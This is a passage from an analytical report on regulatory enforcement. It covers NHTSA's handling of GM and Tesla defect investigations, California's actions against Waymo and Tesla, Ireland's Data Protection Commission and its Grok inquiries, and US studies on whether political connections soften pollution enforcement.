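When GM announced the recall, it acknowledged far fewer deaths than victims' families later claimed. By September 2015 it had acknowledged 15 deaths. GM's compensation fund used a looser test of causation and accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries, out of 4,343 claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GM ignition switch fund pays out $594.5 million* (2015). NHTSA fined GM $35 million, then the legal maximum. The Justice Department charged the company with concealing the defect but deferred prosecution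 in return for $900 million and an outside monitor. GM put its total costs, including repairs and settlements, at about $6.9 billion.

### What the audit found about case selection

The GM decisions were typical of how the office worked. One employee was the first to check every complaint, about 330 a day, and spent half the day on other duties. The employee judged each one within seconds and forwarded about 10%. Three of the screeners assigned to airbags had no training in airbags. DOT OIG also found that the office's software could not read a newer type of Word file, so 12 of 13 relevant reports from GM went unread before the recall.

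Screeners learned to propose only what their managers would accept. One described using a "gut feeling" about whether the office would pursue an issue, and another avoided weak proposals to save work. About 70% of the investigations opened in 2011 and 2012 led to recalls, a high rate that the office achieved partly by avoiding doubtful cases, including some that could have been serious. In 2013 it rejected 32 of 56 proposals concerning cars and other light vehicles, and 18 of those rejections had no documented justification.

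The evidence points to general under-enforcement, which benefited GM along with its competitors, rather than to NHTSA protecting GM. The federal government was GM's largest shareholder in 2010, after rescuing it from bankruptcy, while NHTSA was pursuing Toyota over unintended acceleration. But the 2007 refusal came before the rescue, and DOT OIG's 2011 audit concluded that the agency had followed its usual procedures with Toyota and other makers. NHTSA had also spent nearly ten years ignoring a recreational vehicle maker's failure to submit its death and injury reports. Favouritism is still possible, because an official who wanted to do GM a favour could have rejected the proposal in the same way, without giving a reason, and left the same record.

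NHTSA has since reorganised. It now sends complaints to teams that specialise in particular manufacturers, and its defects office had more than 90 staff in 2020. Yet DOT OIG's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023) made 12 further recommendations. Global News reported that the agency had missed its own deadlines in 26 of 27 sampled investigations from 2018 and 2019. These delays matter for Tesla because they happened before anyone could blame Musk for them.

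### The Tesla investigations

Tesla sells two kinds of driver assistance. Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the one ahead. Full Self-Driving, or FSD, also handles junctions, traffic lights and turns. Despite its name, FSD as sold to ordinary owners requires the driver to watch the road and take over when necessary.

| Opened | Subject | Vehicles | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
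| August 2021 | Autopilot crashes, at first into stopped emergency vehicles | 765,000, later 830,000 | Recall of about 2 million cars in December 2023 |
| April 2024 | Whether that recall worked | About 2 million | Still open in autumn 2025 |
| October 2024 | FSD in poor visibility | 2.4 million, later 3.2 million | Engineering analysis since March 2026 |
| January 2025 | Remote driving feature | About 2.6 million | Closed in April 2026 after software updates |
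| October 2025 | FSD breaking traffic laws | 2.9 million | Tesla's answers due in February 2026 |
| September 2026 | Certification of the Cybercab | 1,000 | Audit opened |
| October 2026 | Robotaxis speeding in school zones | 1,000 | Petition under review |

The Autopilot investigation began with 11 crashes at emergency scenes. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which drivers had apparently misused the system in ways that Tesla should have foreseen. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but issued a software update with more warnings for inattentive drivers. In April 2024 NHTSA closed the case and immediately opened another to check whether the update worked, since updated cars were still crashing and owners could switch part of the update off. In February 2023 NHTSA had also got Tesla to recall about 363,000 cars with FSD over illegal and unsafe manoeuvres at junctions.

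The visibility investigation started with four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. It examines whether FSD detects when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras it depends on, and whether it warns the driver in time. By March 2026 NHTSA had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. It then opened an engineering analysis, which according to NHTSA (2026) will also examine Tesla's changes to the detection system. Chakraborty (2026), in *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, described this analysis as required before the agency can pursue a recall. The preliminary evaluation had taken 17 months, more than twice the target, and the 18-month target for the engineering analysis runs to September 2027.

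In the traffic-law case, opened as *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), NHTSA is investigating cars that drove through red lights and committed other offences. Tesla obtained a five-week extension, to 23 February 2026, after complaining that overlapping federal investigations made it hard to respond (CBT News' *Tesla gets extension in federal probe of Full Self-Driving violations*). Both FSD cases were still open in April 2026, when NHTSA closed its inquiry into the remote driving feature (Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates*, 2026).

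A member of the public submitted the petition about school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) cites three video links as supporting evidence and lists no crashes. The agency must grant or deny the petition, so petitions give outsiders a modest way to raise a question that NHTSA's own screeners might have set aside.

### Musk, the staff cuts and the crash reports

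Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election, mostly to help Donald Trump. From January to May 2025 he was the public face of the Department of Government Efficiency, a team that pushed for staff cuts across the federal government. He had told Tesla's investors in October 2024 that he would use such a role to press for national approval of self-driving cars.

In February 2025 NHTSA dismissed about 30 people, roughly 4% of its staff. Several worked in a small office for automated vehicles created in 2023. By mid-2025, voluntary departures were set to reduce the agency's workforce from 772 to 555. The cuts weakened Tesla's regulator, but they don't show that anyone chose whom to dismiss in order to benefit Tesla. The government was dismissing recent hires at many agencies because they had little job protection, and a new office naturally had many of them.

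Since 2021 a federal order has required companies to report crashes involving driver assistance or driverless systems. Tesla disliked the order, and Trump's transition team recommended scrapping it. In April 2025 the Transportation Department kept it but relaxed the rules, as part of a plan to speed up the development of self-driving cars. Companies no longer had to report a driver-assistance crash merely because a car needed towing, and they got five days instead of one to report serious crashes. Tesla gained most from the narrower rule, since it files most of the driver-assistance reports. Companies still have to report deaths, trips to hospital, airbag deployments and collisions with pedestrians.

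The public learns little from many of these reports because companies can ask NHTSA to withhold details as confidential business information. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two cases in which Teslas had been stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged, for reasons that Tesla redacted. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) covers further deaths in similarly redacted records. Lambert (2026) has tried to keep a running list in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*.

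Such lists are useful, but a crash with the system engaged is not necessarily the system's fault. After a Model 3 hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, federal crash investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot (Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*).

Musk's spending, his government role, the staff cuts and the new reporting rules are documented. It is an inference that he caused the cuts or the rule changes to help Tesla, or that NHTSA's staff became afraid to pursue the company. No instruction to drop a Tesla case has become public. The slow progress of the FSD investigations is weak evidence of favouritism, because NHTSA missed its deadlines in nearly every case it handled in 2018 and 2019.

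NHTSA has also acted against Tesla under Trump. In August 2025 it opened an audit of crash reports that Tesla had filed months late, and two months later it opened the traffic-law investigation. In August 2026 Tesla recalled nearly 3 million cars because their doors may be hard to open after a crash (Sinkewicz 2026, *Tesla recalls nearly 3M vehicles over doors*). These events make it hard to argue that Tesla has had lasting immunity. They are weaker evidence about early 2025, because by August 2025 Musk had left the government and quarrelled publicly with Trump.

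Auditors could settle some of this by interviewing the staff in an audit like the one that followed the GM recall. DOT OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) lists 22 audit reports from October 2025 to March 2026, none of them on NHTSA. Counting the federal cases dropped since 2025 is another way to test for political influence, and it doesn't depend on a single company.

### Waymo as a comparator

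Regulators acted much faster against Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Three of its cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near San Francisco, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo said the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

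The ban lasts until Waymo corrects the problem, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too, its second such halt of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It also issued safety recalls (Chen, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*), and one of them still had no fix at the end of the month.

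Waymo lost access to freeways over incidents in which nobody was hurt, while Tesla went on selling FSD during two federal investigations, one of which involved a death. The difference in technology explains much of this apparent unfairness. A Waymo has no driver, so it needs a state permit to carry passengers, and the DMV can restrict that permit immediately. An owner using FSD is legally the driver and needs only a driving licence. California therefore had a quick remedy against Waymo that it lacked against privately owned cars with FSD. Treating the two differently also makes some sense because an attentive driver can stop a Tesla from entering a construction site.

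Crash data do not justify being harsher on Waymo. The company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Tesla has far more cars on the road, so its larger number of crashes doesn't prove that FSD is more dangerous. Comparing the two would require the miles driven with each system on similar roads and the number of crashes that attentive Tesla drivers prevented. Tesla publishes its own mileage figures, but the redactions make them hard to check. A good safety record would not excuse repeatedly driving into construction zones, because road crews have little protection from a car that fails to recognise a closure.

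Cases handled by the same enforcer are a better comparison. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating Waymo cars that had driven past stopped school buses, and Waymo issued a recall in December. That was much faster than any of the Tesla cases, but Waymo chose to recall, and it could update a fleet of about 3,000 cars that it controlled. Ford's BlueCruise is closer to Tesla's systems because it also relies on an attentive driver. NHTSA took nine months to upgrade its BlueCruise investigation to an engineering analysis, and 17 months to do the same for its investigation of FSD in poor visibility. The gap may suggest selective enforcement, but the Ford investigation was much smaller, covering about 129,000 cars and focusing on crashes into stationary vehicles, and one case is too few to establish a pattern.

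### California's case over Tesla's marketing

California's DMV also challenged how Tesla sold its software. In July 2022 it accused the company of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" and with claims about what the cars could do. It used its power to license companies that make and sell cars in the state, so it did not have to prove that the software had caused a crash.

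The case took more than three years to decide. An administrative judge found the marketing deceptive and proposed suspending Tesla's licences for 30 days. In December 2025 the DMV accepted the finding but gave Tesla time to change its marketing before any suspension of sales. Tesla stopped using the name "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and in February 2026 the DMV said it would not impose the suspension. The threat of suspension got Tesla to change its marketing, but Tesla had sold cars under that name for years while the case was pending, and it paid no fine.

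In October 2026 a federal appeals court undid the certification of a class action in which buyers accused Tesla of misleading consumers about its cars' self-driving abilities (Law360's *Transpo Tracker*). Without a class action, many owners' individual losses will be too small to justify a lawsuit.

### Benavides v. Tesla

People with serious injuries have a stronger incentive to sue. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Florida when he bent down to look for his phone. The car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

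McGee admitted he had been careless, and Tesla argued that he alone was to blame. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put a third of the blame on Tesla and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million. Suits over chatbots also raise the question of how to divide blame between a careless user and the maker of a product that encouraged the carelessness.

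The trial also produced evidence that investigators had lacked. Tesla had said it could not find key data from the crash, but an expert hired by the plaintiffs recovered them from the car's computer. As in the Melton case, a family with a good lawyer investigated one crash more thoroughly than any public body had. Such families are rare, however, and a company can avoid a public trial by paying to settle. Tesla did so in September 2026 in a suit over another fatal crash, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026).

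Tesla appealed the Benavides verdict. In July 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, joined by the attorneys general of Alabama and Georgia, asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, as ifeng's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) reported. They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation and that the trial court should have applied Florida's cap. The cap would cut the total award from $243 million to about $172 million.

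About three weeks before the filing, Uthmeier's fundraising committee received $25,000 from a political committee linked to the Southern Group, a firm that lobbies for Tesla in Florida. Jason Garcia, the journalist who first reported the timing, cautioned that the firm has many clients and that nobody can tie the donation to Tesla. Uthmeier may simply believe the legal argument, which is respectable. A bill to limit manufacturers' liability for advanced driving systems failed to pass Florida's Senate in March 2026, though its sponsor can introduce it again.

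## Data protection in Europe and the Irish regulator

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It covers companies that use the personal data of people in the EU, including to train AI models, and allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Every member state has its own data protection authority, but only one leads when a company operates across borders. For most large technology firms, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). By April 2026, the DPC had imposed about €4.04 billion in fines and collected about €20 million. It is slow, and its early draft decisions were often too lenient. Critics accuse it of protecting the industry it regulates, but it has been just as slow with Irish hospitals and colleges.

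### How the one-stop-shop works

A company with users all over the EU could face 27 investigations of the same conduct. The GDPR avoids this with its one-stop-shop procedure, which sends cross-border cases to a lead authority in the country where the company has its main EU establishment. Companies choose where to put that establishment, so they have some say in who regulates them. Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft, TikTok and X all run their European businesses from Ireland, which offers low corporate taxes and an English-speaking workforce. Amazon chose Luxembourg.

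An Austrian can complain about Facebook to the Austrian data protection authority, which passes the case to the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC). The DPC investigates and writes a draft decision. The other authorities concerned then have four weeks to object. If the DPC rejects an objection, it must refer the dispute to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which consists mainly of the heads of the national authorities. The Board votes, and the DPC must issue a final decision that follows the Board's ruling.

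Other authorities can object only once the lead authority has produced a draft decision. Until then, the lead authority controls when the inquiry starts, how fast it moves and, to a large extent, what it covers. Another authority can act alone only in an emergency, and its measures apply only in its own country for up to three months.

A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so any national authority can act against it. In March 2023 the Italian authority ordered OpenAI to stop using Italians' data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy for about a month. OpenAI has since set up its European business in Dublin.

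### How many cases end in a fine

The best-known figures come from *Data Protection Day* (2025) by noyb, an Austrian campaign group that brings privacy complaints and lawsuits. It used the Board's statistics for 2018–2023, counting both complaints and investigations that authorities began themselves. On average, 1.3% of cases led to a fine. Slovakia had the highest rate, at 6.84%, followed by Bulgaria at 4.19%. Ireland's rate was 0.26%, about the same as Sweden's and higher than France's (0.10%) and the Netherlands' (0.03%). By this measure, Ireland is fairly typical of the richer countries of northern Europe.

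A low fine rate is weak evidence of bad enforcement. Figures in the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* help explain why.

| The DPC in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| New cases | 16,160 |
| New cases that went on to complaint handling | 3,385 |
| Final decisions after an inquiry | 10 |
| Fines imposed | 4, totalling €530.8 million |
| Fines collected | 1, of €125,000 |

Most of the decisions concerned older cases, so these rows do not follow a single group of cases. The first row also includes people who only wanted advice. The DPC closed 11,734 cases in 2025, of which 2,569 were complaints. Its four fines equal 0.03% of all closed cases and 0.16% of closed complaints, so the rate is about five times higher if only complaints are counted. If national authorities count cases differently, that may explain some of the difference between Slovakia and the Netherlands.

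Many complaints should not end in a fine. About 42% of those the DPC received in 2025 were solely about access to a person's own data, and most of these arose from another grievance, such as a quarrel with an employer or poor customer service. Besides fining a company, an authority can reprimand it or order it to change its practices.

Settlements are harder to judge. The DPC closed 208 cross-border complaints in 2025, 163 of them by amicable resolution. A settlement may suit the person who complained, but a company that settles complaints one at a time may be able to keep the practice that caused them.

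noyb contrasted Spain's 378 data protection fines in 2022 with its 3.7 million speeding tickets. The comparison is unfair, since a speeding ticket normally starts with a measured breach and a complaint is only an allegation. Nor does the rate reveal how large the fines are or who pays them. The Dutch authority had the lowest rate in noyb's ranking, yet in August 2026 it fined Uber €825 million. According to MLex's *Uber’s €825m GDPR fine follows cooperation between Dutch, French privacy watchdogs* (2026), that case began with a complaint in France in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers.

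### Why companies have paid so little

Under Irish law, a company does not have to pay a DPC fine until a court confirms it. If the company accepts the decision, the DPC applies to the Circuit Court, which routinely confirms the fine. If the company appeals, the DPC cannot collect anything until the appeal ends.

On 20 April 2026, the Data Protection Commission's *Fines* page listed 35 fines worth €4,038,254,500. The DPC had collected 21 of them, worth about €20 million, of which €17 million came from a single fine on Meta. Another 12, making up 99.5% of the total value, were under appeal, and all but one of these were against technology companies. By September the total had risen to about €4.5 billion, with barely €20 million paid, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

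A company can gain financially by delaying payment of a fine. WhatsApp, which Meta owns, has been contesting a €225 million fine since 2021. If it earns 5% a year on that money, it makes about €62 million in five years, which offsets more than a quarter of the fine unless a court adds interest.

The courts are still deciding how appeals against the DPC's decisions should work. LinkedIn is challenging a €310 million fine, and in December 2025 the High Court spent three days on preliminary questions, such as whether a company may introduce evidence that it never showed the DPC. The court refused Meta's request to try the same questions in two of Meta's appeals. The DPC has mostly pushed for appeals to move quickly. In May 2025 it persuaded the Court of Appeal to overturn an order that had put another of Meta's appeals on hold.

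Companies should be able to appeal fines, but they need not keep the money during the appeal. The European Commission requires companies that contest a competition fine to pay it provisionally or provide a bank guarantee. Irish legislators could adopt a similar rule.

A court can also suspend an order to change a company's practices while the company appeals. In April 2025 the DPC fined TikTok €530 million because staff in China could access European users' data without adequate safeguards. It gave the company six months to comply or stop transferring the data to China. TikTok argued that the orders would cost it billions of dollars, and in November the High Court suspended them until TikTok's appeal is over, on condition that the company tell its users more about the transfers. By June 2026 the DPC was reconsidering the ban after a court ruling (The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission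 reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026)).

### How often other regulators overruled the DPC

Between 2020 and 2023 the DPC issued ten decisions that fined technology companies. Eight had gone to the Board after other authorities objected to the DPC's drafts, and the Board told the DPC to change all eight. The Board's published rulings show how much the DPC and the Board disagreed on the fines.

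| Case | Fine in the DPC's draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, late report of a data breach (2020) | €135,000 to €275,000 | €450,000 |
| WhatsApp, unclear privacy information (2021) | €30 million to €50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook and Instagram, personalised advertising (2022, two decisions) | €46 million to €59 million | €390 million |
| Meta, data transfers to the United States (2023) | None | €1.2 billion |

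The DPC had proposed fines of at most €109 million for these five decisions, but the final fines came to about €1.8 billion. In the other three disputes, the Board made the DPC add or change findings against the company.

The DPC usually answers its critics by pointing out, correctly, that it imposes the largest fines in Europe. CMS's *Enforcement Tracker Report 2026* (2026) put all known GDPR fines at about €6.11 billion. The DPC imposed roughly two-thirds of that total, including the €1.2 billion fine on Meta, which is still the largest. But the DPC regulates most of the largest companies, so one would expect it to impose the largest fines, and it had not wanted to fine Meta at all in that case.

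More recently, the other authorities have had less to object to. None of the DPC's four large fines between September 2024 and April 2025 went to the Board. The DPC may have become tougher or may have learned what the others will accept, and the effect is much the same either way.

In December 2022 the Board told the DPC to examine whether Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were using sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. The DPC sued, arguing that the Board could not order a lead authority to investigate additional issues. The EU's General Court dismissed the case in January 2025 and ordered the DPC to pay costs. The DPC had a reasonable interest in controlling its own inquiries, but the ruling makes it harder for a lead authority to favour a company by examining a minor breach and ignoring a serious one, because it now has to expect an objection.

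### Explanations for the record

Some critics think the industry has captured the DPC, so that it now serves the companies it oversees. They have grounds for suspicion. A handful of American multinationals pay a large share of Ireland's corporation tax, and the government would not want to lose them. In October 2025 Niamh Sweeney, a former lobbyist for Facebook and WhatsApp, became one of the DPC's three commissioners.

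Sweeney's appointment is a legitimate worry for future cases against Meta, especially if Sweeney takes part in them, but it cannot explain anything the DPC did before October 2025. As of April 2026, Meta and its subsidiaries accounted for about 70% of the DPC's fines by value. That doesn't look like favouritism, though the Board deserves much of the credit.

Cases against Irish public bodies are a useful comparison because multinationals have no stake in them. The state education board for Dublin reported a data breach in November 2018, and the DPC fined it in June 2025. In October 2019, the DPC opened an inquiry into a ransomware attack on a hospital laboratory in Tullamore. It finished its inquiry reports in March 2021 but did not send out a draft decision until December 2025. The Google case took a similar length of time. In September 2026, the DPC fined the company €403 million to close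 a 2020 inquiry into its use of location data between May 2018 and February 2020 (Duball, *Ireland's DPC fines Google 403M euros to close 2020 location data inquiry*). Google is challenging the fine (The Irish Times, *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data*, 2026).

The DPC takes about six years over all sorts of offenders, so delay alone is poor evidence that it protects technology companies. Its low draft fines are better evidence of leniency, but they can't be compared with its fines in purely Irish cases. Other authorities do not review those cases, so nobody knows whether they would have found those fines too low as well.

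A lack of resources explains some of the delay. In 2025 the DPC had a budget of €29.1 million and 87 open inquiries, and it ended the year with 295 staff. The TikTok fine was 18 times its budget, but any fines it collects go to the Irish treasury. noyb doubts that more money would help, since the Dutch authority's budget rose by 62% in four years without a significant increase in fines. That period may be too short to judge. The Uber case took six years, so extra staff hired in 2022 might not lead to more fines until much later.

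The cases are also hard, partly because the companies contest every step. In 2018 someone asked Meta for a copy of data that its automated tools did not provide, and Meta refused. The DPC issued a preliminary draft decision on this single request in October 2025, and by December Meta was challenging the draft in court. But Meta's lawyers caused at most part of the first seven years of delay.

The DPC also seems to prefer talking to companies before they break the law. It recorded 1,222 "supervision engagements" in 2025, of which 498 were with multinational technology firms. These conversations may prevent much harm, but they mostly happen in private, so outsiders cannot tell whether the DPC asks as much of one company as of another. A shortage of staff and institutional caution explain the DPC's record better than a wish to protect particular companies.

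### When a regulator may decline to act

In *Land Hessen* (case C-768/21), decided in September 2024, the EU's Court of Justice set out how much discretion data protection authorities have. An employee of a German savings bank had looked up a customer's data several times without permission. The bank disciplined the employee, who confirmed in writing that she had not copied the data or passed it on. The bank reported the breach to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse but did not tell the customer, who found out by chance and complained. The authority took no action against the bank. The customer then asked a court to order the authority to act, preferably by fining the bank.

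The Court of Justice held that an authority that has found a breach does not always have to use its corrective powers, and that a complainant has no right to demand a fine. But the authority must act if action is appropriate, necessary and proportionate to remedy the problem and ensure full enforcement of the GDPR. It may decline to act only in exceptional cases, for instance when the company itself promptly ended the breach and made sure it would not happen again. In an earlier ruling on the credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that national courts must fully review an authority's decision on a complaint.

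A European authority that spares a favoured company has to give a judge a reason related to the breach, which is close to the opposite of the American presumption against reviewing a refusal to enforce. The weakness of *Land Hessen* is that it concerns an authority that had already established a breach. An authority that settles the complaint or never finishes its investigation does not reach that point. The GDPR also lets people sue the company for compensation.

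### Deadlines from April 2027

The EU has tried to deal with unfinished investigations in Regulation 2025/2518, which applies from April 2027. It normally gives the lead authority in a cross-border case 15 months to produce a draft decision. The authority can extend this by up to 12 months if the case is particularly complex. Straightforward cases under a simplified procedure have a limit of 12 months. After the draft, the other authorities can still object and the Board may have to vote, so a final decision in a complex case could take well over two years.

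If the lead authority misses a deadline, it keeps the case, and the company neither wins nor loses by default. The main remedies are already in the GDPR. A complainant can sue an authority that fails to handle a complaint, and another authority can ask the Board for an urgent ruling if it shows that the matter is urgent. The new deadlines should make such lawsuits easier, because a judge can compare the delay with a fixed limit.

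Suing a regulator is still expensive. noyb took the DPC to the Irish High Court, alleging that it had failed to investigate parts of noyb's complaints against Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. noyb withdrew the case in January 2025 and had to contribute to the DPC's costs. Thirteen days later, the General Court ruled that the Board could order the DPC to widen its investigation of the same platforms.

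The regulation is therefore a limited mandatory enforcement trigger. It requires the authority to produce a draft by a certain date but does not prescribe the content, so the draft may propose no fine. Some banking and water laws go further and prescribe the action itself.

### The inquiries into Grok

The DPC's most prominent AI cases concern Grok, xAI's family of models, which Elon Musk's social network X offers to its users. In 2024 X began using Europeans' public posts to train Grok. The DPC applied urgently to the High Court, and X agreed to stop using posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August (Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024)). The court struck out the case a few weeks later, after X promised to keep to its undertaking permanently (Law Society of Ireland's *DPC welcomes end of AI action against X*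 (2024)). X paid no fine, and no judge ruled on whether the training had been lawful.

In April 2025 the Data Protection Commission (DPC) opened a formal inquiry into whether X had lawfully used personal data in public posts to train the models, and whether it had been open about doing so. At the end of 2025, after several rounds of questions to X, the DPC was still gathering information. If the 2027 deadlines had applied, a draft decision would have been due in July 2026, or in July 2027 with the full extension.

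A second inquiry, opened in February 2026, concerns the apparent use of Grok to create and publish sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent (Data Protection Commission, 2026). Neither inquiry has led to a published decision.

Meanwhile, the DPC has continued to change companies' behaviour through requests. In November 2026 it asked X to stop training AI on information about third parties that Grok Bot, X's AI agent, had collected. X confirmed it had paused the practice (EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*, citing Politico). Such requests work faster than an inquiry, but they leave other developers unsure what the law allows, and a company that expects only a request to stop has little reason to check beforehand whether a practice is legal.

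Meta, like X, planned to train AI on Europeans' public posts, but it postponed the project in June 2024 at the DPC's request. It started training in May 2025, after improving its notices to users and its opt-out form, and the DPC did not open a formal inquiry into the training. The DPC thus treated two companies differently for similar uses of data. The difference is defensible because Meta waited and X did not. A critic could answer that waiting does not make the training lawful, and that the DPC has not tested Meta's legal argument as thoroughly as it is supposed to be testing X's.

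## Political ties and federal enforcement in the United States

Most of the evidence so far concerns one company or one regulator at a time, which makes it hard to separate favouritism from chance. American pollution records cover thousands of similar plants over decades, and two statistical studies of them suggest that politics affects how regulators treat companies, though the effect of a firm's own connections appears fairly small. The evidence on technology companies since January 2025 is weaker. The federal government has dropped many cases, a few of them in suspicious circumstances, but the counts do not show that donations were the reason. In the best-documented recent dispute, which is about punishment rather than favouritism, the Pentagon tried to exclude Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, from government work.

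### Water pollution in swing states

Almost every US state gives all its electoral votes to the presidential candidate who wins the state. A president therefore gains more by pleasing voters in a closely divided swing state than in a safe one. *The Selective Enforcement of Government Regulations* (Gulen and Myers, 2024) tests whether this incentive affects enforcement of the Clean Water Act, which requires plants to have a permit to discharge into a river or lake. Plants test their own wastewater and report the results, and inspectors visit as well. In 46 states, a state agency runs the permit system under the supervision of the federal EPA.

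In the draft version of *The Selective Enforcement of Government Regulation*, Gulen and Myers (2018) compared plants on either side of borders between swing states and other states. They included a plant only if another in the same narrowly defined industry stood within 25 miles across the border. Such neighbours share much of the same economy and weather, and often the same river. To identify swing states, Gulen and Myers ranked the states by their Democratic vote and took those nearest the tipping point, which together held about 150 of the 538 electoral votes. The border sample covered 11,398 plants between 1976 and 2014.

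In an average year, regulators recorded violations at 10.9% of plants in swing states and 22.8% of plants across the border in non-swing states. Part of that gap reflects lasting differences between the states. A stricter test, which compares the same plant as its state gains or loses swing status, gives a gap of 5.9 percentage points. To test whether chance could explain this smaller gap, Gulen and Myers simulated 10,000 alternative histories of which states were swing states. In their more realistic version, 2.6% of the simulations produced a gap that large.

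The draft found the effect almost entirely in states that ran their own permit systems, and attributed it to lax supervision by the EPA. But only four states left permitting to the EPA, so the comparison is weak. The published article adds that regulators gave plants in swing states less restrictive permits, which "at least partially" explains the lower violation rates, according to the conclusion quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Is the Clean Water Act Enforced Less Stringently in Battleground States?* This is consistent with the draft's otherwise odd finding that the effect was no larger in election years. Permits last for up to five years, so officials cannot easily loosen them for one campaign.

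The study's main weakness is that it counts recorded violations rather than pollution. A plant with a loose permit can discharge more without breaking any rule, so some of the gap comes from officials setting easier limits rather than overlooking breaches. Plants in swing states might also be cleaner. Gulen and Myers reply that it is hard to think of anything that would make both a state's voters undecided and its factories cleaner, which seems right. The results held under presidents of both parties, but the study concerns favours to whole states and doesn't show whether an individual company can obtain one.

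### Donations and air pollution penalties

Heitz, Wang and Wang, in *Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement*, studied enforcement of the Clean Air Act against individual companies. Companies that donate to politicians differ from those that do not, so the study compares donors with other donors. It uses congressional elections between 1980 and 2010 that were won by less than five percentage points. Luck decides many such races, so companies that backed narrow winners should otherwise resemble companies that backed narrow losers. For each company, the study calculated the share of its candidates in close races who won, then examined how the EPA and state regulators treated the company the following year.

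Companies whose candidates won more often faced just as many investigations, and the study found no difference in regulated emissions, but they received fewer penalties and paid less. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of winning candidates was associated with about 4.4% lower total penalties. By the same estimate, a company whose candidates all won would pay about 13% less than one whose candidates all lost. These percentages are rough because at least three-quarters of the yearly observations involve no penalty, so the figures mix the chance of a penalty with its size.

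Companies therefore seem to receive the favour after an investigation has begun, when officials negotiate with their lawyers. The effect was stronger for large donors, and for companies whose candidates were senior, belonged to the majority party or sat on committees that oversee the EPA or its budget. Heitz, Wang and Wang suggest that officials worry about their agency's funding and their own careers. That is plausible, but the study contains no record of a politician asking for anything, and officials might treat a company leniently without being asked.

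Heitz, Wang and Wang also report that only connections to Republicans helped, but their numbers hardly support a contrast between the parties. The estimated reduction in penalties was slightly larger for connections to Democrats (0.174 on the study's logarithmic scale, against 0.163), but it was less precise and so was not statistically significant. A later study of state governments, *Money and Cooperative Federalism* (2025), did find a partisan difference. States were less likely to join the EPA in court when the defendant had donated to Republican state legislators, but the study found no such pattern for donations to Democratic ones.

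If the 4.4% figure is about right, ordinary donations buy a modest discount. The data do not show that a company can escape the law altogether by donating. But they stop in 2010, when the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision opened the way to much larger political spending, and a gift of several million dollars may not have the same effect as a routine contribution to a congressional campaign.

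### Counting the cases dropped since 2025

Public Citizen, a progressive advocacy group, tracks the corporate investigations, lawsuits and settlements that the Trump administration inherited in January 2025. According to its *Deleting Tech Enforcement*, the administration withdrew or halted 47 of 142 matters involving technology companies within six months. In a one-year update covering companies of all kinds, *Canceled Corporate Enforcement*, Claypool (2026) counted 145 cancelled enforcement actions and 14 frozen ones, together involving 166 companies. Bloomberg Law's *White-Collar Enforcement Sinks Under Trump, Group Says* (2026) put the cancellations at 162. Most of the cancellations and freezes came early, as Public Citizen had already counted 165 affected companies of all types in its technology report, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Admin Has Dropped a Third of All Investigations Into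 Big Tech*.

Claypool found that 55 of the 166 companies had ties to the administration. Of these, 31 had donated to Trump's inauguration or to the new White House ballroom, 17 had former employees or other insiders in the government, and 12 had hired lobbyists close to the administration. The other ties were business dealings with Trump's companies and donations to his campaign. Some companies had several kinds of ties.

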